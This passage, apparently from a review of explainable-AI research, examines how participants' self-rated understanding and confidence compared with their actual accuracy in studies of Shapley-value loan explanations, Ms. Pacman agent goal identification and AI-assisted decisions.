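Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests. A cell was red if its fact about the borrower raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it, with stronger colours for larger effects. The colours came from *Shapley values*, which divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the facts the model used. Having three or more dependents, for instance, lowered one borrower's predicted risk by 7 percentage points from the average of 32%. Participants could load other requests and try out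 invented borrowers.

Forty people took part in a video call with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers took part online without a moderator. Both groups rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage. The researchers explained that 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the facts, and that 7 also meant understanding how they interact.

| Rating after | With a moderator | Alone online |
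|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an account of how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Six of the test questions asked people to choose the model's prediction from five ranges, and two asked them to pick the riskiest or safest of three requests. Random guessing would get 1.86 right on average. People with a moderator got 2.85 right, and people working alone got 2.66. Corrected for guessing, these scores are about 0.16 and 0.13, where 1 is perfect, so people who rated their own understanding above the middle of the scale could predict very little.

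Writing an account significantly lowered the moderated group's confidence, but not that of the participants who worked alone online. The moderated group spent an average of 9.8 minutes exploring the explanations, compared with 3.8 for the online participants, who performed worse and were more confident. Answering the test questions barely changed either group's ratings. Of the 107 online participants, 72 lowered their rating only after they saw how many answers they had got wrong.

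Chromik and colleagues had no control group that rated its understanding five times without explaining anything or taking a test. But repetition alone can't explain the pattern, because the online ratings rose after the first stage and then hardly moved until people saw their results. The last rating may also reflect disappointment. Online participants ended up rating themselves lower than before they had seen any explanation, when they presumably knew less. Even those who got five of the eight questions right, far more than they would by guessing, lowered their ratings. Seeing their results may have changed what people thought a 4 or a 5 should mean, as well as how they judged their own knowledge.

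The timing of the satisfaction scale matters because it is usually given right after the explanation, when people in this study rated their understanding highest.

### Testing confidence on goals in Ms. Pacman

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* is the most direct test of self-reports with reinforcement learning agents. Its lead researcher, Mark Towers, also helped to write the survey of objective measures with Gyevnar. The team trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with its own reward function:

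- "Eat dots" earned 1 point for each dot.
- "Eat energy pills and ghosts" earned 1 point for each energy pill and each blue ghost.
- "Survive" earned half a point for every time step it stayed alive.
- "Lose a life" lost half a point for every time step, so it did best by dying quickly.

The 100 participants, recruited on the crowdsourcing site Prolific, had to choose which of these four goals an agent was pursuing. Each participant answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, in random order:

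- a *similar-situation video* of what the agent did in a comparable moment of its training
- a *reward forecast*, which described the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 time steps in words and a chart
- a *next-action sentence*, which stated what the agent would do next
- a *saliency map* for the next action

Participants rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale. After each kind of explanation, they also rated, from 1 to 5, their overall confidence, how easy it was to identify the goal, and how well the explanation helped them understand the goal. The table shows these overall ratings.

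| Explanation | Right | People with 3 or 4 of 4 right | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-situation video | 53.0% | 44 | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 9 | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next-action sentence | 28.7% | 8 | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 5 | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Someone guessing would be right 25% of the time on average, and about five guessers in 100 would get at least three of the four questions right. By both measures, people shown the saliency map did no better than guessing, and people shown the next-action sentence did barely better.

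#### Why 34.9% flatters the reward forecast

The reward forecast beat guessing overall mainly because of one agent. Participants identified "lose a life" 50.5% of the time and the other three goals about 30% of the time on average. "Lose a life" was the only agent with negative rewards, so anyone who saw a minus sign could pick it without understanding anything else about how the agent played. The other goals all had positive rewards, so people had to work out how often each kind of reward should arrive and how large it should be to tell them apart.

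Participants shown the next-action sentence also did well on a single goal, "survive", answering 46.5% of those questions correctly. But they chose "survive" for 144 of the 400 questions with this explanation, and "eat energy pills and ghosts" for only 59. Someone who picked "survive" that often regardless of the agent would be right on 36% of the "survive" questions. The researchers suspect that people prefer to believe that an agent is trying to stay alive. If so, part of the 46.5% comes from a belief participants already held, which the explanation didn't change.

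With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. The researchers suggest that people and neural networks may disagree about which parts of the screen matter for a goal, which would lead people to the same wrong answer repeatedly. Even with the similar-situation video, people were confused when two agents behaved alike. For the "eat dots" agent, they chose "eat energy pills and ghosts" 46 times and the right answer 41 times.

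#### Ratings that rank the explanations wrongly

All three overall ratings put the explanations in the same order: video, next-action sentence, saliency map, reward forecast. This agreement does not show that the ratings were valid, because the order only partly matched predictive accuracy. The video also ranked first for accuracy, but the next-action sentence scored almost as high as the video for understanding (3.50 against 3.56) and 24 points lower for accuracy. The reward forecast came last in every rating although it was the second most accurate.

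A sentence such as "Ms. Pacman will go left" is easy to read, while the reward forecast requires people to know what rewards are and how agents use them. People may have rated how easy the explanation was to follow, although the question asked how well it helped them understand the agent's goal.

#### Confidence answer by answer

The researchers published the number of answers at each confidence level and the share that were correct. The results below combine those figures across all 1,600 answers.

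| Confidence in the answer | Answers | Right, all explanations | Right, video only | Right, other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unconfident | 44 | 48% | 80% | 44% |
| Unconfident | 229 | 25% | 31% | 24% |
| Neutral | 468 | 33% | 49% | 29% |
| Confident | 677 | 38% | 56% | 30% |
| Very confident | 182 | 37% | 60% | 26% |

Apart from the top row, accuracy seems to rise with confidence and then level off. But much of the rise comes from the video, which people trusted more and used better. For the other three explanations, very confident people did about as well as unconfident people. With the video, accuracy rose at every step from "unconfident" to "very confident".

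The top row has only 44 answers, five of them for the video. If people's true accuracy at this level was the overall 35%, they would get 21 or more of the 44 right about 5% of the time. A few participants may also have given most of these answers, or misread the scale.

The researchers conclude that the next-action sentence had the opposite pattern, with accuracy falling as confidence rose. Their figures hardly support this, because accuracy was 29%, 29% and 30% at the three middle confidence levels, and the fall depends on nine answers at one end of the scale and 48 at the other.

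Confidence could not have tracked accuracy very well with the saliency maps. If people learn nothing about the agent's goal from an explanation, their right answers are lucky guesses, and they cannot tell which guesses were lucky. When an explanation is useless, the warning sign is the level of confidence, and people were confident or very confident in 188 of the 400 answers they gave with saliency maps.

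How overconfident the participants were depends on what they meant by "confident" and "very confident". They gave one of these ratings to 859 answers, and 326 of those (38%) were right. If both ratings mean at least 50% sure, at least 430 of the answers should have been right, so participants were clearly overconfident. But a participant who used "confident" to mean "surer than a guess" could be well calibrated at 38%. Researchers who want to measure calibration should therefore ask for a percentage and tell participants how often a guess would be right.

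### How much weight the Ms. Pacman study can bear

The researchers acknowledge several weaknesses:

- Four questions per explanation are few, so a single lucky answer changes a person's score by 25 points.
- The survey had comprehension questions at the start and before each explanation, but no attention checks later on, so some people may have rushed through it.
- Several participants said they found the task or the explanations confusing.
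- The agents sometimes made moves that didn't serve their goals, which could mislead people who had understood the goal correctly.

Confusion and rushing would lower accuracy for every explanation and may account for part of the poor results, but they would not account for why people rated the next-action sentence so much higher than the reward forecast. Three of the four explanations, including the two most accurate, came from Towers's earlier work. That doesn't invalidate the comparison, but a test of goals favours explanations about the agent's future, and an independent team might have chosen different explanations.

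The article also describes its main result inconsistently. The abstract reports that ease and understanding did not correlate with accuracy, but the list of contributions says they were "weakly correlated" with it. The discussion reports a weak correlation for confidence and none for most of the overall ratings. The researchers give no correlation coefficient for any of the ratings, so a reader can't tell which description is best.

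People who spent longer on the questions had higher overall accuracy (r = 0.325). The researchers call this correlation weak and conclude that slower participants were not significantly more accurate, but with 100 people its p-value is about 0.001. If "weak" can describe a correlation like this, the weak correlation between confidence and accuracy may also be useful. Short tests also make correlations between people look smaller than they are, as with descriptions and predictions of the tank. This shrinkage affects the claim about individuals much more than the comparison of explanations, which averages 400 answers for each.

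Response time was not a good substitute for ratings either. For three of the four explanations, it did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. For the next-action sentence, right answers took longer (p = 0.029), perhaps because people needed time to imagine how a single move might serve each goal. One such result in four tests could easily be due to chance.

In two earlier studies, by Huber and colleagues in 2023 and by Septon and colleagues, participants' ratings failed to reflect gains in accuracy. The researchers say both studies also matched their own finding of poor performance despite high confidence, with little or no correlation between self-reports and accuracy. But in both studies, people who got the better explanation did significantly better than people who didn't, which is hard to describe as consistently poor performance. Differences between groups also can't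 show whether confident individuals were right more often. The article also misdescribes Septon and colleagues' task, in which participants compared an agent's rewards, not two agents.

### Evidence from decisions made with an AI's help

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, found that people's ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they made decisions with an AI's help. Results from tasks in which people predicted the AI's decision from an explanation did not predict performance on real decisions either.

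This second finding complicates the case for replacing ratings with prediction tasks, because researchers who want to improve people's decisions have to measure those decisions. Prediction tasks may still measure mental models, since a person can predict an AI's decision correctly without knowing whether to accept it. Dana, for example, can know that the cart will fetch silver without knowing whether her team needs gold.

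The best evidence for self-reports comes from a 30-item questionnaire by Silva and colleagues. Its items cover whether people could work out for themselves what an agent would do, whether they understood why it used certain information, and whether the explanations were useful. *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction* reports that Silva's group tested the questionnaire on 286 people who interacted with an agent, and that the scores correlated with measures of trust and performance.

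The correlation with trust is weak support, because people who give favourable ratings on one questionnaire tend to do so on another. The correlation with performance is more important, but the survey doesn't report its size, and it might not be caused by understanding. If the agent gives good advice, people who like its explanations may follow the advice more often and score well without knowing how the agent works.

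The wording may also have helped. To answer the item "I would not understand how to apply the explanations to new questions," a person has to imagine a new case and judge whether they could handle it, which is close to what a prediction task requires. Rating "The explanation is satisfying" doesn't require this. If specific items work better, a researcher studying the cart could ask, "Could you tell which way the cart would go if the gold were further away?" Ben would probably still say yes. But a person who had never thought about distance might notice the gap in their understanding, as Chromik and colleagues' moderated participants did when they had to write down how the model worked.

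### Studies that measured both

Ratings and accuracy rose together most clearly in the study of the coffee-making robot. Elsewhere, ratings often followed how pleasant or easy the material was. People gave low marks to counterfactual pictures with visual flaws and to a technical forecast of rewards, even though both helped them. The table lists studies of reinforcement learning agents first, then studies of other AI systems. "Agreed" means that the same explanation came out ahead on both ratings and accuracy, or that the two rose together.

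| Study | Accuracy | Ratings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* | 65% right with the explanation, 27% without | Satisfaction and trust were higher with it | Agreed |
| Huber and colleagues, 2021 | Highlights raised the object score | Satisfaction rose, confidence hardly changed | Mostly agreed |
| Madumal and colleagues | The abstract causal graph gave the best predictions | Explanations seemed more satisfying, but ratings of understanding and trust did not rise significantly | Partly agreed |
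| Septon and colleagues, Ms. Pacman | Reward bars clearly improved answers | Bars scored no higher than highlights | Mostly parted |
| Septon and colleagues, driving | Reward bars improved answers | Confidence and satisfaction did not change | Parted |
| Huber and colleagues, 2023 | The new pictures doubled the score | Satisfaction leaned downwards | Parted |
| *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* | The video was best and the reward forecast second | The video came first and the reward forecast last | Partly agreed |
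| Chromik and colleagues | Slightly better than guessing | Averaged between 3.95 and 4.75 out of 7 until people saw their results | Parted |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Performance on decisions made with an AI | Trust and preference did not predict it | Parted |
| Silva and colleagues, as Wachowiak and colleagues report | Performance with an agent | Questionnaire scores correlated with it | Agreed |
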